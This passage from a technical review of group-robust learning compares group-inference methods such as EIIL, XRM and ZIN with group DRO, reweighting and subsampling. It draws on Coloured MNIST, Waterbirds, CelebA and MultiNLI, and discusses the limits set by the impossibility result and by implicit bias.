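3. Add up the second classifier's weights for all the groups of a class, which gives a classifier for the classes themselves.

If $Z$ is the matrix whose rows are the text features of the class names, the first step multiplies the image features by

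$$\Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z.$$

Zhu and colleagues analyse the effect in a linear regression. If a real feature is positively correlated with the spurious one, given the remaining features, then the regression compensates for its removal by giving the spurious feature more weight. On Waterbirds, a classifier that can't easily recognise a waterbird relies more on the water in the background, so it makes more of the mistakes that reveal the minority groups.

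They compared the inferred sets on Waterbirds with those of JTT and of CA, a method that uses the mistakes CLIP makes when it hasn't been trained on the task. All three methods used the same CLIP image network. The image counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Method | Recall for the worst group | Precision | Worst-group images found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 46.4% | 15.6% | 26 | about 141 |
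| JTT | 78.6% | 24.1% | 44 | about 139 |
| PPA | 80.4% | 44.3% | 45 | about 57 |

PPA finds only one more image of the worst group than JTT does, so its advantage comes almost entirely from having fewer false positives. If the second step gave each inferred set the same share of the training weight, the worst group would get nearly twice as much weight with PPA, because PPA's set has higher precision.

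Zhu and colleagues report that PPA has higher worst-group accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, than earlier methods that don't use training group labels. They also prove that PPA's second and third steps give the classifier with the lowest possible average error over groups, if the group probabilities are correct. But PPA differs from JTT in its training step as well as its groups, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence that precise inference helps than the results of experiments that change only the groups.

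## Coloured MNIST: inferred groups that beat the official ones

Han and Zou scored GIC's groups against human labels, which assumes that those labels describe the right groups. On Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two colours, group DRO scores about 10% with the dataset's own labels and about 70% with inferred groups that barely match those labels.

### The dataset and its official environments

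Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made Coloured MNIST from the standard MNIST digits in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Colour the image green if the final label is 0 and red if it is 1, then switch the colour with a probability that depends on the environment.

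An environment is a part of the data that comes from one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one camera. Coloured MNIST has two training environments of 25,000 images each. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The shape of the digit predicts the final label 75% of the time in every environment, because they all have the same label noise.

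These environments are not groups in the sense used so far, which would combine the label with the colour. Each official environment contains both kinds of image, those whose colour agrees with the label and those whose colour does not:

| | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% environment | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 90% environment | 22,500 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Total | 42,500 | 7,500 | 50,000 |

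Over the whole training set, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so ERM learns colour. Arjovsky and colleagues measured ERM's accuracy at 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A model trained on grey versions of the images reached 73.0%, close to the 75% possible from shape alone.

Most papers report this test accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. A classifier that uses only colour has 10% test accuracy but 0% worst-group accuracy, because it misclassifies every image whose colour disagrees with the label.

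### Two ways to divide the same images

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, which makes it easy to work out what group DRO should learn. The table gives the error rates of a colour-only classifier and a shape-only classifier, for the official environments and for a partition by whether colour agrees with the label.

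| Partition | Part | Error using colour | Error using shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official environments | 80% environment | 20% | 25% |
| | 90% environment | 10% | 25% |
| | worse of the two | 20% | 25% |
| By agreement | colour agrees | 0% | 25% |
| | colour disagrees | 100% | 25% |
| | worse of the two | 100% | 25% |

Group DRO should learn colour from the official environments, as ERM does, because the colour classifier has the lower worst-case error there. It should learn shape from the partition by agreement, because the colour classifier is wrong on every image in one part.

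Using both features doesn't change this. When shape and colour point to different labels in the 80% environment, colour is right in four out of seven cases, so the best rule still follows colour. With the partition by agreement, no rule based on the two features has a worst-case error below 25%.

The reason is that no weighting of the official environments makes shape a better predictor than colour. Let $d$ be the share of the total training weight on images whose colour disagrees with the label. The colour classifier's weighted error is then $d$, and the shape classifier's is 25%, so shape is better only if $d$ is above 25%. But $d$ is 20% in one official environment and 10% in the other, and every weighted average of the two lies between these values. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under technical conditions, a model that minimises the highest error over the environments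 is also a stationary point of some weighted average of their errors. Group DRO therefore can't learn to ignore colour if no weighting of the environments would make ERM do so.

The partition by agreement removes this limit, because $d$ can take any value. Group DRO can give each part half the weight, which makes colour unrelated to the label.

The official environments also identify the minority images poorly by the familiar scores. Treated as a guess at the images whose colour disagrees with their label, the 80% environment has a recall of 67%, a precision of 20% and an enrichment of only 1.3. The partition by agreement has an ARI of 0.01 with the official environments, about as low as EIIL's published score on Waterbirds. Someone who took the official environments as the true groups would therefore reject the partition that makes group DRO work.

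Combined with the class labels, the partition by agreement gives exactly the four groups defined by label and colour, so the good results here don't come from poor groups. The inferred labels can beat the official ones because the official ones describe something other than these four groups.

### What invariant risk minimisation gets from the official labels

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the environments for a different training step, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. In practice, they minimise

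$$\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2_{w=1},$$

where $\Phi$ is the model, $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $w$ scales the model's outputs. The penalty is zero only if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss in any environment.

A colour classifier can't meet this condition, because it should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% in the other, and any single confidence level is wrong in at least one of them. A shape classifier should be 75% confident in both. The difference between 80% and 90% is too small for group DRO to work but large enough for IRM, which reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment. So whether a partition is good enough depends on the training step that follows.

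The 66.9% is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test environment to choose the model's settings. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) still uses a variant of the dataset with known environments, but it models the differences between environments instead of removing everything that varies.

### EIIL: dividing the data by a reference model's mistakes

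EIIL, which appeared in several of the earlier comparisons, is the method of Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. It uses IRM's penalty in reverse. The steps are:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities to make the penalty as large as possible.
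3. Draw an environment for each example from its probabilities.
4. Train a new model on the two environments with IRM or group DRO.

With $N$ training examples and two environments, the objective in the second step is

$$\max_q\sum_{e}\big\|\nabla_w\tilde R^e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi,q)\big\|_{w=1},\qquad \tilde R^e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi,q)=\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Suppose there are two classes, and let $s_i$ be the reference model's score for example $i$, positive if it predicts class 1 and negative if it predicts class 0. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the example contributes $(\sigma(s_i)-y_i)\,s_i$ to the gradient, where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. This contribution is negative if the prediction is correct and positive if it is wrong. Contributions with opposite signs cancel within an environment, so the penalty is largest when one environment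 holds all the correct predictions and the other all the mistakes. EIIL should therefore find nearly the same partition as JTT, which explains why the two methods behaved so similarly on CelebA.

If the reference model predicts from colour alone, it misclassifies exactly the images whose colour disagrees with the label, so its mistakes split the data by whether colour and label agree. Creager and colleagues measured how much this split improves on the official one. Among images of the same colour, the share with label 1 differs by 10 percentage points between the official environments and by 100 points between the two inferred groups.

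They then compared IRM with official and inferred environments, averaging over ten runs:

| Training | Environments | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| IRM | official | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| IRM | EIIL, with an ERM reference model | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| IRM | the ERM model's correct predictions and mistakes | 73.9% | 69.0% |
| IRM | EIIL, with a hand-coded colour classifier | 75.9% | 68.0% |
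| ERM on grey images | none | 75.3% | 72.6% |

EIIL's environments beat the official ones by 2.9 points, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.7 between runs. The advantage is modest because IRM already does well with the official environments. Dividing the data directly by the ERM model's mistakes works as well as the optimisation, as expected from the calculation above. The hand-coded colour classifier doesn't improve the result, so the remaining gap to the grey images probably comes from IRM rather than errors in the partition.

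Other methods without environment labels did much worse. GEORGE, for example, scored 12.8%. Creager and colleagues suspect that it fails because it infers groups within each class, while a good environment here contains both classes. This can't be the whole explanation, since XRM, discussed below, also gives group DRO separate groups for each class and succeeds.

With its default settings, LfF reached 90.0% in the test environment but only 15.0% in training. No model that relies on shape can exceed 75%, so LfF must have learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggests. This is an extreme version of the reversed correlation that probably lowered accuracy when Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from JTT's error set. High accuracy in this test environment therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned shape.

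### When the reference model learns the wrong feature

EIIL works only if the reference model relies on the spurious attribute. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise, which is 25% in the standard dataset. Colour still predicts the label correctly 85% of the time when the noise changes, but shape becomes more accurate as the noise falls, and is a better predictor than colour when the noise is below 15%.

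With more than 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM with official environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. An ERM model that has learned shape makes mistakes on images with flipped labels, so the inferred environments differ in whether shape agrees with the label, and IRM learns to avoid shape. When the researchers used the hand-coded colour classifier as the reference model, EIIL did well at every noise level.

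They found the same dependence in a regression problem, where they set by hand how much the reference model relied on a spurious feature. EIIL gave good results only when the reference model relied on that feature heavily. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference model trained for one epoch than with models trained longer.

On CivilComments, the researchers tuned the choice of reference model on validation data with true groups. The best reference model predicted the same class for every comment, so its mistakes were all the comments in the other class, and EIIL became group DRO with the class labels as groups. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO with true group labels. This gain, like those from class balancing, did not require recovering the true groups.

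An experiment with census records tested how much of EIIL's gain comes from the partition. Creager and colleagues changed the data so that race and sex predicted income in training but predicted the opposite in the test set. On the test set, ERM scored 31.1% and EIIL 79.8%. IRM with random environments scored 17.6%, so the penalty did not help without a suitable partition. When they kept EIIL's environments but removed the penalty, accuracy was 69.2%. The smaller environment still had as much total weight as the larger one, so most of the gain came from extra weight on the examples the reference model got wrong.

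### XRM: two networks that reinforce each other's mistakes

EIIL and JTT usually need true validation group labels to stop the first model at the right time. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, tried to remove this dependence. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), makes the first model rely more and more on the spurious attribute as training continues. It works as follows:

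1. Divide the training set at random into two halves and assign one network to each. A network trains only on its own half, with a loss that balances the classes.
2. At every training step, have each network predict the labels of the half it doesn't train on. If its prediction differs from an example's current label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that grows with the network's confidence.
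3. Repeat the training with different settings, and keep the pair of networks for which the largest share of labels has changed by the end.
4. Put an example in the "mistake" environment if either network misclassifies its original label, and in the other environment if both are right. Do the same for the validation set.
5. Combine the two environments with the class labels to form groups, and train the final model with group DRO or another method that uses groups.

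If a network gives its predicted class a probability of $p$ and there are $K$ classes, the probability of replacing the label is

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\left(p-\frac1K\right).$$

For two classes this is $2p-1$. A network with 50% confidence changes no labels, and one with 95% confidence changes nine out of ten of the labels that differ from its predictions.

Early in training on Coloured MNIST, the networks learn that green usually means 0. If a green image is labelled 1, the network that hasn't trained on it predicts 0 with some confidence, and XRM may change the label to 0. The other network then trains on a label that agrees with the colour. As more labels change, colour predicts the labels even better, and both networks rely on it more. In the end, the changed labels follow the colour, and the networks' mistakes on the original labels are the images whose colour disagrees with those labels.

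Each network makes its predictions on examples it hasn't trained on, because a large network can memorise minority examples and classify them correctly without learning the real feature. Pezeshki and colleagues found that XRM needs both the held-out predictions and the label changes to work well.

### Group DRO with official and inferred labels

On Coloured MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues compared the official environments with those XRM inferred, for several training steps. They chose settings using only data with the training correlations, not the test environment. In the first column, the class labels serve as groups.

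| Training step | Class labels only | Official environments | XRM's environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| group DRO | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| group reweighting | 10.0% | 10.3% | 69.4% |
| group subsampling | 10.0% | 9.9% | 65.2% |

They list these figures as worst-group accuracies, but a classifier that uses only colour would score 0% on the label-and-colour groups where colour predicts the wrong label. The figures of about 10% must therefore be accuracies in the test environment.

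Group DRO learns only colour with the official labels, as expected from the error rates, but comes within about five points of the 75% ceiling with XRM's labels. The training step is the same in both cases, so the gain of almost 60 points comes from the groups. This gain is much larger than the few points Han and Zou measured with a fixed training step, because group DRO can't learn shape at all from the official environments.

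Reweighting and subsampling also fail with the official labels, because there is almost no imbalance for them to correct. The two environments are equal in size and the classes are almost balanced, so the four combinations of class and environment already have nearly the same number of images.

ERM doesn't use groups in training, but in this comparison the groups influenced its settings and stopping point. Choosing these with XRM's groups raised ERM's accuracy only to 11.3%, so better model selection can't explain the success of the other methods.

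### Identical data with opposite answers

XRM and EIIL succeed on Coloured MNIST because shape happens to be the feature that stays reliable. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) constructed a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is the reliable feature. A researcher who sees only the pooled images and labels can't tell the two datasets apart.

In Coloured MNIST, the label matches the shape 75% of the time in both environments, and the colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time. In MCOLOR, the label matches the colour 85% of the time in both environments, and the shape matches the label 80% or 70% of the time. Pooling the environments gives the same four proportions in both cases:

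| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

In the test environments, colour matches the label only 10% of the time in Coloured MNIST, as does shape in MCOLOR.

A method that sees only pooled data should learn the same classifier from both datasets, apart from random variation. Suppose that this classifier follows shape for a fraction $b$ of the images on which shape and colour conflict, and follows both when they agree. Its test accuracies are then

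$$A_{\text{Coloured MNIST}}=10\%+65\%\cdot b,\qquad A_{\text{MCOLOR}}=85\%-75\%\cdot b.$$

Any increase in $b$ raises one accuracy and lowers the other, so the result on Coloured MNIST predicts the result on MCOLOR. The measurements of Lin and colleagues follow this prediction closely:

| Method | Uses official environments | Coloured MNIST | MCOLOR, predicted | MCOLOR, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
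| ERM | no | 14.5% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 19.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 19.9% | 84.7% |

For the three methods without environment labels, the prediction is off by about two points at most. The same approach that gives EIIL high accuracy on Coloured MNIST makes it fail on MCOLOR. Only IRM does well on both, because it uses the official environments, which show which feature's relation to the label changes. The official labels therefore contain information that no method can recover from the pooled data, even though using them made group DRO fail on Coloured MNIST.

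Pezeshki and colleagues repeated the test with XRM and group DRO. They also added a second pair of datasets, in which shape is the better predictor when the data are pooled. The ceiling is the accuracy of a model that uses only the reliable feature.

| Dataset | Pooled accuracy of shape | Pooled accuracy of colour | Reliable feature | ERM | XRM | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 75% | 85% | shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
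| MCOLOR | 75% | 85% | colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Inverse Coloured MNIST | 85% | 75% | shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Inverse MCOLOR | 85% | 75% | colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM beats ERM on both datasets where shape is the reliable feature and loses on both where colour is reliable. The two datasets in the second pair have the same pooled data, but XRM scores 82% when shape is reliable and 40% when colour is, compared with 67% and 75% for ERM. XRM depends mainly on which feature a network learns faster, so it still identifies colour as the feature to avoid on Inverse Coloured MNIST, even though shape is the better predictor there. EIIL failed in a similar situation, when low label noise made shape more predictive than colour.

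The exact figures are puzzling, however. No rule based on shape and colour that scores 71% on Coloured MNIST could score more than about 37% on MCOLOR, yet XRM scored 57%. The two ERM results are also too high to come from the same classifier. Something other than the pooled training data must have differed between the runs, perhaps how the researchers chose the settings. ERM's 37% on Coloured MNIST, compared with 10% in their main experiment, also suggests different settings. Lin and colleagues' results are therefore the cleaner demonstration.

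### What the impossibility result rules out

Lin and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any dataset pooled from several environments in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others are spurious but related to it. In each case, another process would generate exactly the same pooled data, but with at least one of the spurious features stable. The inputs and labels alone therefore can't show which features a model should use.

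The same applies to partitions. The right way to divide the pooled images is by whether colour agrees with the label for Coloured MNIST, and by whether shape agrees with it for MCOLOR. Any score computed from the images, the labels and a proposed partition has the same value in both cases, so it can't show that the partition is right. This includes the silhouette score, the size of EIIL's penalty and the number of labels that XRM changes. Such scores can still help in choosing settings, but only if an assumption about the spurious attribute holds. ARI, precision and recall avoid the problem only because they compare the partition with labels from outside the data.

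JTT, EIIL, LfF and XRM all similarly assume that the first model picks up mainly the spurious attribute. This assumption is reasonable for backgrounds in bird photographs but held less well in Joshi and colleagues' slow version of SpuCoSun.

Lin and colleagues propose using extra information instead, such as when or where each example was recorded. Their method, ZIN, learns to assign examples to environments from this information alone. It looks for the assignment in which separate classifiers for each environment improve most on a shared model, while training the shared model to minimise that improvement. They proved that ZIN can identify the stable features if the extra information meets certain conditions, and that it fails otherwise. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues form environments from attributes of the data that are independent of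 the label. Their method needs no extra information, but their proof requires additional assumptions about the data.

### Are the annotated groups the right target?

Human group labels reflect a decision about which feature a model should ignore. On Waterbirds, that decision suits both the task and group DRO, but the official labels of Coloured MNIST suit IRM and not group DRO. A low agreement score may therefore mean either that the inferred groups are bad or that the annotations are the wrong target for the training step.

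Pezeshki and colleagues found a less artificial example in PACS, a dataset with seven classes of objects in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) that serve as the annotated environments. In one experiment, they kept the photographs for testing and used XRM to divide the other images into two environments. For houses, the division roughly followed the styles, with 97% of the art images in one environment and all the sketches in the other. For dogs, XRM put every image in the same environment, so the division had zero agreement with the styles.

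They then trained models with CORAL, a method that makes the network's features similar across environments, and measured accuracy on the style that was hardest for a model that had not seen it in training. Accuracy was 77.7% with the annotated styles and 77.3% with XRM's environments, compared with 72.6% for ERM and 71.6% for random environments. XRM's two environments did almost as well as the annotated styles, although they matched those styles poorly in most classes. Random environments did not improve on ERM, so the gain depended on how the data was divided.

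*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) studies physical systems observed under unknown conditions. Even when the true number of environments is unknown, it chooses the ones that let the final model generalise best, rather than trying to match an annotated partition.

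## Correct group labels that bring no gain

Group DRO failed on Coloured MNIST because the official labels divided the data into groups that didn't suit the method. Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI don't have this problem, but correct labels sometimes bring little or no gain there either. This is usually because a large network can fit every training example, which leaves little training loss in any group for group DRO to reduce.

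### Group DRO on networks that fit the training data

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO, using true group labels, under three conditions. First, they trained each network with its standard settings until it fitted almost the whole training set. Then they raised the $\ell_2$ penalty from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. Finally, they returned to the standard settings and stopped training after a few epochs. All figures in the table are worst-group accuracies.

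| Condition | Benchmark | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard settings | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| strong $\ell_2$ penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
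| early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, training with group labels doesn't change worst-group accuracy on CelebA and raises it by less than a point on MultiNLI. The models trained with and without the labels both classify nearly every training example correctly, so both are close to optimal for the average loss and the worst-group loss. Their worst-group test accuracy is low because they generalise poorly. On CelebA, both fit the worst group almost perfectly in training but classify only 41% of it correctly in the test set.

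A regularised network can't fit every training example, so the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. ERM fits the small groups poorly, while group DRO keeps worst-group training accuracy high, and most of that accuracy carries over to the test set.

The gaps between ERM and group DRO in the regularised rows exaggerate the benefit, because regularisation also harms ERM. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Regularisation improves group DRO over its result under standard settings by eight or nine points on Waterbirds, about 46 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.

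Waterbirds is also an exception to the general pattern. Sagawa and colleagues write that the two methods perform similarly under standard settings, but group DRO is 17 points better on Waterbirds. Both models fit the training set perfectly, so correct labels can still affect which of the many perfect fits a network learns.

The kind of regularisation also matters, as early stopping helped on MultiNLI but a stronger $\ell_2$ penalty didn't. Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds group DRO model, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, the same adjustment that PG-DRO uses. With $C=2$, the value that worked best on the validation set, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land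 and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

### Why the weights stop mattering

The mathematics is clearest for logistic regression on separable data, where some linear classifier gets every training example right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent without regularisation then converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier,

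$$\hat w=\underset{\|w\|=1}{\arg\max}\;\min_i\; y_i\,(w\cdot x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of example $i$, $y_i$ is its class ($+1$ or $-1$), and $w$ holds the model's parameters. The example's margin is $m_i=y_i(w\cdot x_i)$, which is positive if the model classifies it correctly. The maximum-margin classifier makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

Weights on the examples don't appear in this formula. To see why they drop out, suppose example $i$ has weight $q_i$. Once the model classifies it confidently, its logistic loss is about $e^{-m_i}$, so its weighted loss is

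$$q_i\,e^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\log q_i)}.$$

Counting an example a hundred times is like subtracting $\log 100\approx 4.6$ from its margin. On separable data, gradient descent keeps increasing all the margins without limit, so a fixed difference of 4.6 matters less and less.

A small example shows what this means for a minority group. Suppose there are 20 training images, 19 from majority groups and one from a minority group. Each image has three features:

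- a background of strength 1, which points to the right class in majority images and to the wrong one in the minority image
- a bird of strength ½, which always points to the right class
- an incidental detail of strength 2, such as a twig, which appears in no other image

The table gives the maximum-margin solution, scaled so that every training image has a margin of 1. New images have none of the incidental details from the training set.

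| Training images | Parameter for background | Parameter for bird | Margin of a new majority image | Margin of a new minority image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 20, with any positive weights | 0.53 | 0.58 | +0.82 | −0.24 |
| one majority, one minority | 0 | 0.22 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

When trained on all 20 images, the model classifies the one minority image correctly only because it has memorised the twig. It misclassifies new minority images whether that training image is counted once or a thousand times. Discarding 18 majority images fixes this, because the background then predicts the correct label for only one of the two remaining images, so the model ignores it.

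Upweighting does work in this example if an $\ell_2$ penalty stops the margins from growing. When the minority image counts 19 times, the model classifies new minority images correctly as long as the penalty keeps its confidence on the majority training images below about 63%. Counting the minority image 100 times raises this threshold to about 84%. Without upweighting, the model misclassifies new minority images at every penalty strength.

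Soudry and colleagues also showed that convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. A network can reach 100% training accuracy long before the effect of the weights fades, which may be why group DRO still helped on Waterbirds under standard settings.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) deals with fixed weights, so its result doesn't cover group DRO, where the weights change during training. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to any method that keeps reweighting the examples, provided that the weights settle at positive values.

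The proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the model has more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels. The weights on the examples therefore affect the path training takes but not the final parameters.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, upweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, even with an $\ell_2$ regularisation coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, they reached different parameters, but the training loss no longer reached zero. For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that if regularised training still gets the loss below $\varepsilon$, the model's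 predictions differ from those of ERM by at most a multiple of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Regularisation must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before group weights can change the predictions much.

These proofs cover linear models and extremely wide networks trained indefinitely, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently. The result also depends on the loss function. If the loss falls as a power of the margin, $m^{-\alpha}$, instead of exponentially, a weight of $q$ in effect divides the margin by $q^{1/\alpha}$, and this effect doesn't fade as the margins grow. Zhai and colleagues mention such losses as one way to make reweighting work. *Contextures* (2025) repeats their main conclusion for models with more parameters than examples.

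### Upweighting and subsampling in large models

If fitting the training data is the problem, larger models should do worse on minority groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by varying model size. They used true group labels to give each group the same total weight.

Among networks of the same design trained on CelebA with widths from 1 to 96, the narrowest had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while those wide enough to fit all the training data were below 40%. On Waterbirds, logistic regression on 90 random combinations of features from a fixed network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, but models with enough combinations to fit all the training data reached 57.6% at best. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

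Subsampling reversed the trend: larger models had higher worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a large network trained on equal-sized groups reached 84.9%, ten points above the best upweighted model, with about the same average accuracy. It used 3.4% of the training images.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a model has to memorise. A classifier that relies on the background must memorise the minority images, while one that relies on the bird must memorise the images where the bird is hard to recognise. Among models that fit all the data, training favours the one that memorises less.

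Suppose the bird is hard to recognise in 10% of the Waterbirds images. A model that relies on the background then has to memorise 240 images, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise about 480, so the model learns to use the background. Subsampling leaves 224 images. The background is misleading in 112 of them and the bird is unclear in only about 22, so the model learns to use the bird instead. Upweighting leaves the original counts of 240 and 480 unchanged.

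In simulations, the harm from larger models disappeared when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious feature with noise. They proved that a linear model with many noise features can have a worst-group error of at least two thirds when it fits every training example, compared with less than a quarter for a small model trained with upweighting. The proof assumes extreme imbalance, with at most one minority example in 2,001.

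*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another possible reason. It proves that discarding data to balance the groups can lower a maximum-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. Large groups contain more of these examples, and the maximum-margin boundary depends on them.

Idrissi and colleagues found the same difference between reweighting and subsampling in full-size networks. They compared their best results with their best under only weak regularisation, meaning a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four standard benchmarks.

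| Method | True groups in training | Best settings | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| JTT | no | 74.1% | 64.2% |
| group resampling | yes | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 70.2% |
| group subsampling | yes | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Without strong regularisation, group resampling is only about two points better than ERM, even though it uses correct labels. Subsampling performs almost as well as it does with strong regularisation. Group DRO drops by ten points but stays well above ERM, so correct labels help more here than the theory predicts for infinitely long training.

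*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a library for testing models on data from several sources, cites evidence that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small balanced dataset can make it more robust than fine-tuning it on a large unbalanced one.

### What subsampling costs on MultiNLI

The smallest of the six MultiNLI groups has 1,521 sentence pairs, so cutting every group to that size leaves 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, or 4.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues compared four training steps on MultiNLI, with ten runs each. The table gives the mean worst-group accuracy and the standard deviation across runs. ERM uses the group labels only to choose settings and the stopping point.

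| Training step | Class labels only | True groups | XRM's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.9 ± 2.0% | 72.0 ± 1.2% | 69.1 ± 1.9% |
| group DRO | 68.6 ± 1.4% | 73.4 ± 4.8% | 72.1 ± 1.0% |
| group reweighting | 66.9 ± 1.8% | 71.3 ± 1.7% | 70.2 ± 1.3% |
| group subsampling | 69.7 ± 1.4% | 52.4 ± 25.8% | 72.0 ± 1.2% |

On average, subsampling with the true groups is 17 points worse than subsampling with class labels alone and 21 points worse than group DRO. But the standard deviation of 25.8 points suggests that a few runs did very badly while most did normally. For example, seven runs at 69% and three at 14% would give about the same mean and spread.

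Idrissi and colleagues measured 68.9% for the same method, with a standard deviation of only 0.8, so 52.4% is not typical. In their experiments, subsampling with true groups was about one point better than ERM but nine points worse than group DRO. Subsampling on MultiNLI therefore usually misses most of the gain that group DRO gets from the same labels.

XRM's groups didn't cause this instability, probably because the smallest group is much larger. ERM models misclassify nearly a fifth of the MultiNLI test pairs, so groups based on mistakes should contain many thousands of examples, and subsampling would discard fewer examples.

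Keeping all the data but giving each group equal weight doesn't always raise worst-group accuracy either. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, upweighting with true labels reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, far above ERM. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. They tuned the $\ell_2$ penalty and the stopping point for all three methods, so a lack of regularisation can't explain the failure. They think upweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

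Only 7% of the MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word, but balancing the groups gives these pairs half of the training weight. This supports Idrissi and colleagues' view that full balancing is too drastic for this dataset. When training a neural network, group DRO may also find models that no fixed weights would produce. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weighting always gives the group DRO solution when the loss is convex, but they also constructed a non-convex example in which no fixed weighting gives it.

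### CivilComments and ImagenetBG

In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments on CivilComments, using true group labels for validation raised worst-group accuracy, but also using them in training brought no further gain. ERM scored 67.2% when they chose its settings without group labels and 74.0% when they used true validation labels. Group DRO, with true labels in both training and validation, scored 73.8%. On MultiNLI, group DRO beat ERM with true validation labels by only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Using the labels in training raised accuracy much more on Waterbirds, from 66.4% to 86.5%, and on CelebA, from 55.1% to 88.3%.

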